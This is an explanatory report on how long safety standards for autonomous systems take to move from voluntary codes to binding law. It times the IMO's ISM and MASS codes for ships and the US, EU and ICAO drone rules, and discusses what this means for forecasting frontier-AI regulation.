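# How long autonomous-systems standards take to move from voluntary codes to binding rules

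## What does it mean for a voluntary code to become binding, and how is the time measured?

Autonomous systems are machines and programs that carry out a task with little or no human control from moment to moment, such as crewless ships, drones, self-driving cars, and medical software that reads a scan and suggests a diagnosis. Safety rules for these systems often start as advice. An engineering body publishes a technical standard, a trade group agrees on a code of practice, or a government agency issues guidelines, and companies may follow the document or ignore it. Some of these documents later become law, while others remain advice for decades. How long this takes matters now for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that develop them, because much of what those companies do about safety began as voluntary promises.

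### Soft law and hard law

Lawyers call rules without legal force soft law and rules with legal force hard law. Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen's *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions* defines soft law as non-binding norms, codes of conduct, principles, standards or guidelines, and extends the term to insurers' conditions for coverage and journals' conditions for publication. Measuring the time from voluntary code to binding rule requires narrower definitions. Here, a voluntary code is a published guideline, industry code, technical standard or public commitment that nobody has a legal duty to follow. A binding rule is a treaty provision, statute or regulation whose breach has legal consequences.

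The name of the issuer is not enough to tell whether a text is voluntary or binding. Schiff (2026), in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, sorts the field by issuer. Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or, in transport, SAE International write technical standards by expert consensus, and these are voluntary unless a law cites them. Trade groups and individual companies publish their own codes. Legislatures and regulators make binding rules, but public agencies also publish voluntary advice, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Treaty organisations also issue both recommendations and documents that bind governments.

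Schiff analysed more than 500 AI standards and found that most remain voluntary. Lawmakers still rely on these standards because they lack the time and expertise to settle technical details themselves. Schiff objects that this moves decisions from legislators, who answer to voters, to opaque committees that industry sometimes captures. Adopting a finished standard saves lawmakers years of drafting, but they also inherit whatever the committee left vague.

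### Five routes from code to rule

A treaty organisation can make its own code compulsory. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, does this by amending a treaty, usually the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). By 1989 its codes for ships carrying chemicals or gas in bulk were already compulsory. The speed of the change depends heavily on the amendment procedure. Under older treaties, an amendment took effect only after, typically, two thirds of the member states had accepted it, and IMO's *Conventions* records that none of the amendments adopted to the 1960 version of SOLAS between 1966 and 1973 received enough acceptances. Under the "tacit acceptance" procedure of the 1974 version, most technical amendments take effect on a set date unless more than a third of the governments, or governments with at least half of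 the world's merchant tonnage, object. This generally takes 18 to 24 months. Governments, rather than IMO, enforce the treaty. Each does so on ships under its own flag, and may hold an unsafe foreign ship in port.

A public authority, whether a lawmaker or a specialised regulator, can also write its own rule and take the substance from a voluntary text. In December 1995 the Council of the European Union did this for roll-on/roll-off ferries, the kind that vehicles drive onto. It put the International Safety Management (ISM) Code, IMO's text on how shipping companies should manage safety, in the annex to a regulation. The regulation obliged ferry companies to comply "as if the provisions thereof were mandatory", in the words of the European Parliament's *Safety management of roll-on/roll-off (Ro-ro) passenger ferries* (1995). The Council also added terms, including a yearly check on each company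 and a power for governments to suspend a dangerous service.

A shorter way is incorporation by reference, in which a law or regulation makes an existing standard compulsory by citing it. The ISM Code also took this route. NIST's *International Management Code for the Safe Operation of Ships*, an entry in a database of standards that US regulations cite, lists the 1993 edition. In US federal rules, such a citation fixes the edition, so a revised standard has no legal force until the agency updates its rule. A regulator can also treat a standard as an accepted means of compliance, which is one sufficient way to meet a binding rule but not the only way. According to Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations*, a Washington State bill, HB 2157, would similarly presume that an AI developer has complied if it follows NIST's framework or ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation.

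Legislatures sometimes write companies' existing promises into law. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies pledged to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 required large developers to publish such frameworks. Fryc reports that they must also disclose whether and how far they follow national standards, international standards and industry best practice. A developer that follows few standards can meet this disclosure duty by saying so.

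By the last route, courts, insurers or buyers can make a code compulsory in practice without a lawmaker, as when an insurer refuses cover to a firm that ignores a standard or a buyer writes the standard into a contract. In US negligence cases, judges have long accepted industry standards as evidence of what a careful company would have done. Fryc cites a 2012 decision connected to a suit involving Royal Caribbean Cruises, in which a federal court in Florida treated advisory guidelines as admissible on that point, though not conclusive. Meeting a standard does not guarantee protection, since courts have ruled against manufacturers that did so but failed to warn of a remaining danger they knew about.

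Codes can also move from binding back to voluntary. Colorado's legislature was the first in the United States to require organisations that deploy AI to align their risk management with NIST's framework, ISO 42001 or a comparable text, but a state working group later proposed deleting those references.

### The common clock

This report uses three dates to compare such different histories. The start date is the day someone published the first voluntary code addressing the technology or the hazard. Accidents, speeches and calls for guidelines do not count as the start. The adoption date is the day a lawmaking body formally passed the first binding rule on the same matter. Companies seldom have to obey a rule on the day it passes, so the report uses a separate application date, the first day on which at least some of those covered by the rule had to obey it. The lag is the time from the start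 date to the application date, counted in days and divided by 365.25 to give years.

When a rule makes a standard compulsory by citing it, the lag is measured using that rule's dates. If courts or insurers make the standard compulsory instead, there is no adoption date, so the measured lag keeps growing. The lag can therefore overstate how long a company could safely ignore a code.

A code that has not yet become binding has a start date but no application date, so it gives only a minimum lag. Statisticians call such cases right-censored. Leaving them out would make codes appear to become law faster than they do, because the slowest codes are the most likely to still be voluntary.

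### The ISM Code, date by date

On 6 March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* flooded and capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge, killing 193 people, according to the British government's page on the accident, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*. Mr Justice Sheen, who led the inquiry, faulted the company's management as well as the crew for what he called "the disease of sloppiness", a phrase quoted in IMO's *Safety management and safety culture*. Later that year IMO's Assembly, which includes all its member states, asked for guidelines on how companies should manage safety on board and ashore.

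IMO (1989) issued the first guidelines on 19 October 1989 "in a recommendatory form only" and merely asked governments to encourage shipping companies to use them. The guidelines covered safety policy, accident reporting, qualified crews, the master's authority and emergency drills. IMO (1991) issued a revised version on 6 November 1991, after two committees had reviewed the original in the light of experience.

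On 4 November 1993 the IMO Assembly replaced the revised guidelines with the ISM Code, in resolution A.741(18). The *International Management Code for the Safe Operation of Ships* (1993) goes well beyond the 1989 text. Each company should run a documented safety management system, audit it internally, and name a person ashore with direct access to top management. The Code also provides for one certificate for the company and one for each ship. Inspectors can check a certificate more easily than a general commitment to good practice.

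The Code was still voluntary, but the Assembly "strongly" urged governments to apply it by 1 June 1998 and noted that its Maritime Safety Committee was already drafting an amendment to make it compulsory. On 24 May 1994 the governments party to SOLAS adopted that amendment as a new chapter IX, which took effect on 1 July 1998.

Passenger ships, tankers and bulk carriers had to comply that day, and Marine Link's *ISM Code Enters Second Phase of Implementation* (2002) reports that the remaining ships under SOLAS followed on 1 July 2002. European ferries had already been under the Code since 1 July 1996, with temporary exemptions for some Greek and sheltered-water services. The recitals in EU Monitor's *Regulation 1995/3051* (1995) show that the Council knew the treaty date and chose to act two years before it.

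The lag in years therefore depends on where the clock starts and whose obligation stops it:

| Clock starts | EU ferries (1 July 1996) | Passenger ships, tankers and bulk carriers worldwide (1 July 1998) | Other ships under SOLAS (1 July 2002) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First guidelines, 19 October 1989 | 6.7 | 8.7 | 12.7 |
| Revised guidelines, 6 November 1991 | 4.7 | 6.7 | 10.7 |
| ISM Code, 4 November 1993 | 2.7 | 4.7 | 8.7 |

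The definition above is based on the hazard, here the poor management of ships, so the lag is measured from 19 October 1989. It is 8.7 years worldwide and, as a separate result, 6.7 years in the EU. There is a reasonable case for starting in 1993, because the ISM Code is the text that became compulsory, and its audits and certificates are a large part of what companies then had to do. But by November 1993 the committee was already working on the binding amendment, so starting then would leave out the years in which governments were deciding whether to make the rules binding.

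Even the 1989 starting date involves some judgement. That year's guidelines refer readers to existing guides from trade groups such as the International Chamber of Shipping. The lag is not measured from those guides because they covered working routines and checklists more than how a company organises itself. Someone who defined the hazard more broadly would count them and get a longer lag.

Of the 8.7 years, 4.6 passed between the first guidelines and the adoption of SOLAS chapter IX, and 4.1 between adoption and application. The second period is about twice the usual time for a SOLAS amendment. The Assembly had already named a 1998 deadline in 1993, so the most likely explanation is that governments wanted to give companies time to build their systems, not that the procedure stalled.

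An unfinished case gives only a minimum for the lag. In the same history, the code was 6.2 years old on 1 January 1996 and no company yet had to obey it, so an analyst could have said only that the lag would exceed 6.2 years.

### Forecasting from past cases

Lags like these are the data for reference-class forecasting, which predicts a new case from the record of similar past ones. The method grew out of work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who in 1979 described the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take even when they know that similar projects ran late. In a 1994 experiment by Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross, students expected to finish their theses in 34 days on average and took 56. Forecasters make this mistake because they reason from the plan, in which each step looks manageable, and forget delays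 that they cannot yet name. In reference-class forecasting, the forecaster first picks a set of past cases similar enough to be informative (the reference class), then works out how often or how fast the outcome came about in that class (the base rate), and only then adjusts for what is special about the new case. Bent Flyvbjerg, a scholar of large construction projects, turned this into a working procedure for transport schemes in the early 2000s.

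The weak point is the choice of class, which can change a forecast by years, as the ISM Code shows. Governments amended the Code five times between 2000 and 2013. Based on the dates in Deutsche Flagge's *ISM Code / Amendment Status*, a table from the German flag administration, four of those amendments took effect about a year and a half after adoption and the fifth after 3.6 years. A forecaster who took "changes to IMO safety rules" as the class would expect a new duty within two years or so. One who took "first-time conversion of an IMO guideline into law" would use the 8.7 years that the original Code took, measured from its first guidelines. Both classes accurately describe the same organisation's record, so the forecaster has to decide which one the new case resembles. That is even harder when the new case is frontier AI and the past ones are ships, drones, cars and medical software.

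## How long are autonomous ships taking?

The move from voluntary codes to binding rules is unfinished for autonomous ships. Industry bodies published the first voluntary texts in 2016. In May 2026 IMO adopted a safety code for these ships, but only as a recommendation, and no treaty will oblige shipowners to follow it before 2032. The move has already taken more than ten years, and it will take about fifteen and a half if IMO keeps to its timetable.

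IMO calls these vessels Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS), a term that includes some ships with seafarers aboard. IMO's *Autonomous shipping* lists four degrees of autonomy: a ship with automated processes and seafarers aboard ready to take over, a remotely controlled ship that still carries seafarers, a remotely controlled ship that carries none, and a ship whose operating system makes decisions itself.

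### The first voluntary texts

Classification societies are private bodies that write technical rules for ships and inspect ships against them, often on behalf of the flag state, the country where a ship is registered. Lloyd's Register, a British society, published guidance on autonomous ships in 2016. That year a British trade association also issued a short code of conduct for companies that build or run uncrewed vessels, followed by a longer code of practice in 2017. The order and exact dates of the 2016 texts are uncertain, so the timeline here starts in mid-2016, which could be wrong by up to six months either way.

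IMO's own work began a year later. Its Maritime Safety Committee accepted a "scoping exercise" on 13 June 2017, according to the fourth version of the British code, *MASS UK Industry Conduct Principles and Code of Practice*. Delegates sorted the provisions of existing safety treaties into those that would prevent autonomous operation, those that might need amending or clarifying, and those that raised no problem. This took until May 2021. IMO's Legal Committee finished a parallel review that July, and the committee that deals with port formalities finished in May 2022.

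The reviewers found that the treaties were written for ships with crews. Nobody had settled what "master" or "crew" meant on a ship with no one aboard, or whether a person steering from shore counted as a seafarer. Rules on firefighting, maintenance, watchkeeping and bridge alarms also relied on people being aboard to act. The Legal Committee, however, concluded that the liability treaties could accommodate autonomous ships without major change.

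Companies wanted to test ships at sea while the review was under way. On 14 June 2019 the Maritime Safety Committee approved the *Interim Guidelines for MASS Trials*, IMO's first voluntary text on the technology. Under the guidelines, trials should be at least as safe as existing treaties require, with qualified operators and protection against cyberattack. The guidelines cover only trials, so they provide no route to ordinary commercial service.

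### Drafting the Code

Drafting of a full code began in April 2022. National delegates exchanged texts between meetings, and a joint group from the three committees handled questions that involved more than one of them. *Non-Mandatory MASS Code Development*, a set of slides by Batista, an IMO technical officer, records how some of these questions were settled. By 2023 the Maritime Safety Committee had decided that a master is always responsible, whatever the mode of operation. In May 2024 it accepted that the master can delegate some tasks but never the overriding authority. It also dropped high-speed craft from the Code, because separate provisions for them would have added too much work.

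The International Association of Classification Societies (IACS, 2026) reports that the Committee finished more than a dozen chapters of the MASS Code in June 2025 and that a smaller group completed the provisions on crews and training that autumn. The Committee adopted the whole Code at its session of 13 to 22 May 2026 and invited governments to give effect to it from 1 July 2026. That is not an application date as this report uses the term, because a government or company that ignores the invitation breaks no treaty.

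### What the Code asks of ships and companies

Much of IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) is goal-based. A goal-based rule states a result, and the designer shows that the ship achieves it, whereas traditional ship rules often specify the equipment a ship must carry. For example, the Code provides that people must be able to override an autonomous navigation system from any place where they can control navigation. The means of override should be simple, immediate, and independent of the system it overrides. The general benchmark is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship.

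A company that wants approval starts with a "concept of operations" describing where the ship will sail, which functions software or remote operators will perform, and who will supervise them. The flag state examines the design in steps and can issue provisional certificates while tests continue. The company also assesses the risks of cyber incidents, software failures, fire and interactions between systems. Where designers cannot remove a hazard, they should add independent layers of protection. One such layer is a fallback state, chosen in advance, that the ship enters when it can no longer operate within its limits.

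Ships controlled from land need a remote operations centre, which should hold a certificate for every ship it operates. Adding a second ship may mean reopening the first approval. Remote operators should have at least the qualifications that the international convention on seafarers' training (STCW) requires for their role.

Responsibility stays with a human master. The master may work from the remote centre, but if anyone is aboard, the master should be aboard too. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at a time. A navigation system should not use or change a voyage plan until the master approves it.

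The Code applies to cargo ships covered by SOLAS, but only where the flag state judges the other rules impracticable or insufficient. It excludes passenger ships, high-speed craft, warships and government ships on non-commercial service. IMO also invites governments to apply it, as far as practicable, to ships under 500 gross tonnage.

The drafters wrote the Code so that it could later become law. For instance, it contains model certificates, which inspectors will need if compliance becomes compulsory. But nearly every provision uses "should", which a binding version will have to replace with "shall".

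### A timetable that moves in four-year steps

IMO has always planned to follow the voluntary code with a compulsory one. Cain and Orford (2022), in *Slow Steaming to a Mandatory International MASS Code*, reported the first road map, which scheduled the voluntary code for late 2024 and the compulsory code to take effect on 1 January 2028. A year later, according to IACS (2023), the Committee confirmed the late-2024 date and planned to adopt the compulsory code in the first half of 2026.

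By May 2024 the draft was well behind schedule and chapters needed restructuring. MarineLink reported that the Committee had postponed the voluntary code to May 2025 and the compulsory one to 2032. That December, the Committee postponed the voluntary code again, by a year, but kept the 2032 date, according to MarineLink's *MSC 109 Advances Autonomous Ship Code*.

| Road map agreed | Voluntary code adopted | Compulsory code adopted | Compulsory code in force |
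|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022, confirmed June 2023 | Second half of 2024 | First half of 2026 | 1 January 2028 |
| May 2024 | May 2025 | By 1 July 2030 | 1 January 2032 |
| December 2024 | May 2026 | By 1 July 2030 | 1 January 2032 |
| May 2026 | Done | By 1 July 2030 | 1 January 2032 |

Under the original plan, then, the meeting of May 2026 would have adopted the compulsory code. It adopted the voluntary one instead.

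The voluntary code slipped by about a year and a half and the compulsory one by four years. The difference comes from the SOLAS calendar. IMO normally brings SOLAS amendments into force only once every four years, on 1 January 2028, 2032 and so on, to spare shipyards and owners from constant changes. It must adopt an amendment about eighteen months before its slot. IMO can make exceptions, but a draft that misses the cut-off by a few months will usually wait for the next slot.

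IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026) records that several delegations called the 2030 and 2032 dates unrealistic and proposed 2036. The working group conceded that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as the target for adopting the compulsory code, noting that it might have to revisit that date.

Some of the delay came from the Committee's decision to consult IMO's specialist sub-committees on training, radio, ship design and fire safety only after it had adopted the voluntary code. This made the voluntary code easier to finish but left much of the detailed review for the binding one. In May 2026 the working group ran out of time before it could write its requests to the sub-committees.

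Delegations also disagreed about how fast to go. One insisted that the Code be consistent with the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and reserved its right to regulate autonomous ships entering its waters. Others pointed out that many developing countries lack the expertise to supervise such ships. The Cook Islands asked how IMO would secure a fair transition for seafarers who might lose their jobs. But One Sea, an industry association, pressed for strict timelines to avoid delays to the compulsory code.

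### How a recommendation becomes a treaty duty

The next stage is an "experience-building phase", during which governments and companies use the voluntary Code and report what works. IMO did this before with its convention on ships' ballast water, and South Korea proposed a three-stage plan based on that precedent. Japan suggested a standard feedback form. The findings should inform the compulsory text, including binding standards for remote operators, which the Committee chose to leave for later. It is still unsettled whether a remote centre can legally count as an extension of the ship's bridge. The voluntary Code lets each flag state decide, although one delegation argued that nobody yet had enough experience to judge.

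The phase has no agreed framework yet. The working group did not get to it in May 2026, and the Committee passed the job to its next session, which runs from 14 to 18 December 2026, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026). As of 5 December, that session has not yet met. Its working group on autonomous ships is due to draft the framework, a reporting template, the design of a data repository and the delayed requests to the sub-committees. The SOLAS amendments proposed for adoption at the session concern other subjects.

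According to IMO (2026), work on the compulsory code and a new SOLAS chapter to make it binding will begin in 2028. The chapter can be short because it mainly needs to require ships to comply with the Code. The treaty would then incorporate the Code by reference, which is how the ISM Code on safety management became compulsory.

Under the tacit acceptance procedure in Article VIII of SOLAS, IMO circulates a proposed amendment at least six months before the Committee considers it. The Committee expands to include SOLAS governments that are not IMO members. Adoption requires a two-thirds majority of the SOLAS governments present and voting, with at least a third of all SOLAS governments present. The amendment then goes to every SOLAS government, and those that do not respond count as consenting. It is deemed accepted after a set period, normally two years but reducible to one, unless enough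 governments object, by number or by tonnage. It enters into force six months later. A government that objected is not bound, and any other may delay applying the amendment for up to one further year.

The road map leaves 18 months between 1 July 2030 and 1 January 2032, the shortest period that SOLAS allows. Any lost time therefore has to be made up during drafting.

Tacit acceptance speeds up only the steps after adoption. It cannot help when governments will not put a text to the vote, as with IMO's climate rules. Adoption of those rules slipped again in a session that ended on 4 December 2026, according to Gao (2026), in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*. SOLAS also does not stop a flag state from writing the MASS Code into its own law now, as the European Union did with the ISM Code for ferries. Its shipowners would then be bound by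 the code years before 2032.

### How long earlier IMO codes took

Four earlier codes have gone from recommendations to binding SOLAS requirements. The table below counts each from the first IMO text on the subject, because classification societies often had their own rules earlier, as they did for gas-fuelled engines. Autonomous ships appear twice, counted once from the first IMO text and once from the 2016 industry texts, which are the starting point under the general definition. The minimum lags are counted up to 5 December 2026.

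| Code | First voluntary text | Binding rule adopted | First application | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous goods (IMDG) | 27 September 1965 | 24 May 2002 | 1 January 2004 | 38.3 |
| Solid bulk cargoes (IMSBC) | September 1965 | 4 December 2008 | 1 January 2011 | 45.3 |
| Polar waters (Polar Code) | 23 December 2002 | 21 November 2014 | 1 January 2017 | 14.0 |
| Low-flashpoint fuels (IGF) | 1 June 2009 | 11 June 2015 | 1 January 2017 | 7.6 |
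| Autonomous ships, from IMO's trial guidelines | 14 June 2019 | Planned by 1 July 2030 | Planned for 1 January 2032 | More than 7.4; 12.6 if on time |
| Autonomous ships, from the industry texts | Mid-2016 | Planned by 1 July 2030 | Planned for 1 January 2032 | More than 10.4; 15.5 if on time |

The International Maritime Dangerous Goods (IMDG) Code tells shippers how to pack, label and stow explosives, flammable liquids, poisons and similar cargo. A 1960 conference on safety at sea asked for a single international code because national rules differed, and IMO's Assembly recommended one in 1965. There was no practical way to make it binding until 1980, when the 1974 version of SOLAS took effect and allowed tacit acceptance of amendments. The 1960 version, in force until then, had an unworkable amendment procedure.

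That still leaves 22 years in which IMO had the procedure and did not use it for this code, most likely because few governments saw an urgent need. SOLAS already contained general duties to classify, pack and mark dangerous cargo, and many maritime countries had put the detailed code into national law. IMO acted in 2002 to make the rules uniform, so that a container packed in one country would meet the rules of the next. It left some parts, including the training of shore staff, as recommendations for several more years.

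The code for solid bulk cargoes, such as coal and ore, has a similar history. The best-known hazard of these cargoes is that fine, damp ore can turn to liquid under a ship's vibration, shift to one side and capsize the ship. IMO recommended precautions in 1965 and made a revised version, the International Maritime Solid Bulk Cargoes (IMSBC) Code, compulsory in 2011. Again, SOLAS already imposed some general duties, and the argument for making the code binding was that everyone should apply the same text. Ships kept sinking from this cause in the meantime, so a known and deadly hazard was not enough by itself to make the code binding quickly.

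The Polar Code became binding faster, and an accident helped prompt it. IMO's guidelines of December 2002 covered only Arctic waters. In November 2007 the cruise ship *Explorer* struck ice and sank off Antarctica. Everyone aboard survived, but the sinking drew attention to how far polar passengers were from help. In 2009 Denmark, Norway and the United States proposed binding rules, and the IMO Assembly extended the guidelines to the Antarctic. In 2014 the Committee adopted the Code with a new SOLAS chapter. New ships had to comply from 1 January 2017, and existing ones from their first major survey after the start of 2018. The lag is only 7.1 years if measured from the wider 2009 guidelines.

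The IGF Code, which covers ships that burn gas or other low-flashpoint fuels, is the fastest of the four. The industry had its own reason to want a binding text. SOLAS generally barred fuels that give off flammable vapour below 60 °C, which ruled out liquefied natural gas on most ships, but new limits on sulphur in ships' exhaust made that gas attractive. An owner who wanted to use it had to persuade each flag state to accept special arrangements. An agreed code replaced that negotiation with a known set of conditions.

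Autonomous ships resemble gas-fuelled ships more than dangerous cargo. The existing treaties were written for ships with crews aboard, so a company that wants to operate without one needs permission, and a compulsory code would give it the same permission from every flag state. That should lead the industry to support making the code compulsory. But gas carriers had been burning their own cargo as fuel for decades before IMO wrote the IGF Code, whereas there are still few autonomous ships to learn from. Japan's national programme, among the more advanced, is running its second-stage trials with four vessels and two remote centres. The experience-building phase could end with too little data to settle the disputed points.

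If the MASS Code becomes binding in 2032 as planned, it will have taken 12.6 years from IMO's first guidelines, more than the fuel code and slightly less than the Polar Code. If the compulsory text misses the July 2030 cut-off and IMO makes no exception, the date moves to 2036 and the total to 16.6 years. A date between the two is less likely. IMO has four years left to run a trial phase, which still has no plan, and to complete a second round of drafting, so 2036 is a serious possibility.

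## How long have drone rules taken?

Drone rules have taken anywhere from about a year and a half to more than thirty-five years to go from voluntary text to binding requirements. The range is wide because regulators dealt with each problem separately, so each has to be timed separately. The table covers rules from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the European Union and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil aviation.

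| Matter | First voluntary text | Binding rule adopted | First application | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: small drones flown for work (Part 107) | 9 June 1981 | 28 June 2016 | 29 August 2016 | 35.2 |
| US: electronic identification (Remote ID) | About 1 January 2020 | 15 January 2021 | 16 September 2022 | 2.7 |
| US: flights beyond the pilot's sight (Part 108) | 2017 | Due by 7 December 2026 | Not set | More than 9.4 |
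| EU: risk assessment for medium-risk flights (SORA) | June 2017 | 24 May 2019 | 31 December 2020 | 3.5 |
| ICAO: authorisation of international flights | 2011 | 7 March 2012 | 15 November 2012 | 1.4 |
| ICAO: licences for remote pilots | 2011 | 2018 | 3 November 2022 | 11.3 |
| ICAO: aircraft, operators and control links | 2011 | In stages, early 2020s | Scheduled for 26 November 2026 | 15.4 |

Where only the year of the first text is given, the lag is counted from 1 July and could be off by up to six months either way. US adoption dates are the dates the rules appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

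### Flying was already restricted

Aviation law covered drones before anyone wrote a code for them. In the United States, any device that flies is legally an aircraft, and a civil aircraft needs a registration, an airworthiness certificate and a certified pilot. A 1968 rule also requires aircraft operators to "see and avoid" other aircraft. The FAA's *Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016) explains that drone operators could not comply because the rule was written for a pilot looking out from inside the aircraft.

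A company that wanted to photograph a roof or inspect a power line by drone therefore had no routine way to do so legally, and a new binding rule mostly gave it permission. Owners of gas-fuelled ships were in a similar position before IMO wrote a code for them. The lags for commercial drones partly measure how long companies waited to be allowed to fly, rather than how long they were free to ignore a code.

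### From the model-aircraft circular to Part 107

The first American text was a single page for hobbyists, the FAA's advisory circular *Model Aircraft Operating Standards* (9 June 1981). It "encourages voluntary compliance" with a few safety standards. Flyers should choose a site away from populated areas, stay below 400 feet, notify the airport when flying within three miles of it, and give way to full-scale aircraft.

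Small drones later made the same kind of flying commercially useful, and in 2007 the FAA announced that businesses could not rely on the circular. For several years it was unclear whether the agency could punish them. It fined Raphael Pirker $10,000 for a 2011 flight filming a university campus, but in March 2014 an administrative judge threw out the fine, partly because the FAA had regulated model aircraft only through voluntary guidance. That November the National Transportation Safety Board, which hears appeals in such cases, reversed the decision and held that an unmanned aircraft is an aircraft under the FAA's statutes and regulations.

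In 2012, Congress ordered a rule for small drones. The FAA published a proposal on 23 February 2015, received more than 4,600 comments, and published the final rule, Part 107, on 28 June 2016. It took effect on 29 August. Drones under 55 pounds could fly for work without an airworthiness certificate if they stayed within sight, below 400 feet and under 100 miles per hour, normally in daylight. The remote pilot had to pass a knowledge test, and the FAA estimated that qualifying would cost $150.

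The 35.2-year lag between the circular and Part 107 is a poor guide to how fast the FAA regulates. Part 107 repeats the circular's height limit and duty to give way, so both texts address the same hazard. But most of what the circular covered was model aircraft that Part 107 excludes if they meet certain conditions in the 2012 Act, and nobody in 1981 was trying to make the circular law. The FAA dates its effort to bring small drones into national airspace from 2008. The eight years from then to Part 107 are a better measure of how long the work took, though no voluntary code marks their start.

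The same limits became binding on hobbyists later. The 2012 Act barred the FAA from writing new rules for most model flying, so in 2016 the agency could add only a ban on endangering other aircraft. Congress made the 400-foot ceiling a legal condition of ordinary hobby flights in October 2018, 37.3 years after the circular.

### Permission for one operator at a time

The FAA let some operators fly drones before Part 107 was ready. Section 333 of the 2012 Act let the government decide that some low-risk drones could fly without an airworthiness certificate, and the FAA used it to grant exemptions. An exemption releases a named applicant from a regulation it cannot meet, on conditions the agency sets. The FAA granted the first in 2014 and had issued thousands by the time Part 107 was ready. These exemptions allowed much the same flights as Part 107 later did.

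Part 107 then created a similar route for flights it did not otherwise allow. The FAA expected the technology to change quickly, so the rule lets the agency waive most of the operating limits, including the requirement to keep the drone within sight, if an applicant shows that the flight would be safe. The main difference from an exemption is that the rule itself provides for waivers. Both bind only the holder, who must follow the stated conditions.

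Regulators can grant case-by-case permission on a large scale. According to Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data*, approvals for flights beyond the pilot's sight rose from 1,229 in 2020 to 26,870 in 2023. The FAA gave these approvals through waivers, exemptions and air carrier certificates. The Choctaw Nation of Oklahoma holds a waiver covering 377 square miles. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026) counts more than 2,000 agricultural drone operators and seven drone companies certified as air carriers.

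This middle stage gives a regulator evidence about what works before it writes a general rule, and it also shapes that rule. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the waivers for flights beyond sight have mostly relied on a transmitter called ADS-B Out, which broadcasts an aircraft's GPS position. A drone with a receiver can steer clear of any aircraft that carries the transmitter but will not detect an aircraft without it. That gap became the main point of dispute over Part 108.

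Operators still wanted a general rule, because an applicant has to make its safety case and wait for an answer. *Long-Awaited Proposed BVLOS Drone Rule Published* (2025), from the business aviation association NBAA, described the industry as relying on "a web of waivers and exemptions". The FAA has started using AI to process waiver applications faster, as a June 2025 presidential order directed.

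### Remote ID

Remote ID works like an electronic licence plate. A drone broadcasts an identifying number, its position, and the position of its control station or take-off point. Anyone nearby with a receiver can pick this up, but only the FAA and authorised police can match the number to a registered owner. In 2016, Congress told the FAA to work with industry on standards for Remote ID. ASTM International, a standards body, approved the first edition of its specification, F3411, in 2019 and published it that winter.

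The FAA was writing its rule at the same time. It published a proposal on 31 December 2019 and the final rule on 15 January 2021. Manufacturers had to comply from 16 September 2022, 2.7 years after the proposal, and pilots from 16 September 2023, 3.7 years after it.

The rule specifies what a drone must broadcast and how reliably, but leaves the radio format to an accepted means of compliance. Manufacturers therefore needed an FAA-accepted standard before they could certify anything. The agency accepted a revised edition of F3411, with some additions, on 11 August 2022, five weeks before the manufacturers' deadline. It then delayed enforcement against manufacturers until 16 December. It also delayed enforcement against pilots until 16 March 2024, because add-on broadcast units were scarce. Measured to March 2024, the lag is 4.2 years.

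ASTM's F3411 standard covers two methods of remote identification, local radio broadcast and transmission over the internet. The FAA proposed requiring both for most drones, but dropped the internet requirement after commenters objected to its cost and to poor coverage in rural areas.

### Part 108: flights beyond the pilot's sight

Flying beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) makes parcel delivery and long pipeline inspections worth doing by drone. Voluntary standards for these flights date from 2017, when ASTM published F3196, a guide to seeking approval for them. The move to binding rules is still unfinished after about 9.4 years.

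Work on a general rule began in June 2021, when the FAA chartered an advisory committee whose members included the delivery companies Amazon Prime Air and Wing. The committee submitted its report on 10 March 2022, three months late. The report was almost 400 pages long and made 70 recommendations. The FAA then took almost three and a half years to publish a proposal.

Congress tried to speed this up. The FAA Reauthorization Act, signed on 16 May 2024, gave the FAA four months to propose a rule. The FAA missed that September deadline, and in an October letter the House Transportation Committee (2024) urged it to move quickly. The committee read the Act as requiring a final rule within twenty months of enactment, by January 2026. But the law, now in the U.S. Code as *Beyond visual line of sight operations for unmanned aircraft systems*, sets the deadline at sixteen months after the FAA publishes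 its proposal, so publishing late also postponed the deadline for the final rule.

President Trump set shorter deadlines. The White House's *Unleashing American Drone Dominance* (2025), an executive order signed on 6 June, called for a proposed rule within 30 days and a final rule within 240, "as appropriate". The FAA published the proposal on 7 August, a month late, and missed the 1 February 2026 deadline for the final rule.

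| Step | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal, under the 2024 Act | 16 September 2024 | Published 7 August 2025 |
| Proposal, under the executive order | 6 July 2025 | Published 7 August 2025 |
| Final rule, under the executive order | 1 February 2026 | Missed |
| Final rule, under the 2024 Act | 7 December 2026 | Under White House review since 10 July 2026 |

The final rule has not been published. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December that it was still with the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews major regulations. By 5 December the review had lasted 148 days. The normal limit is 90 days, though an agency can ask to extend it. The 2024 Act sets no penalty for a late rule.

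The proposal covers drones of up to 1,320 pounds flying at or below 400 feet. Companies would no longer need a waiver for each operation, and the FAA would approve the operating company and hold it responsible for training its staff. Flights would fall into five categories based on how many people live below, with stricter conditions over denser areas. Manufacturers could declare that a drone meets an accepted means of compliance instead of getting the certification used for airliners. Industry standards would then enter the law as they did for Remote ID.

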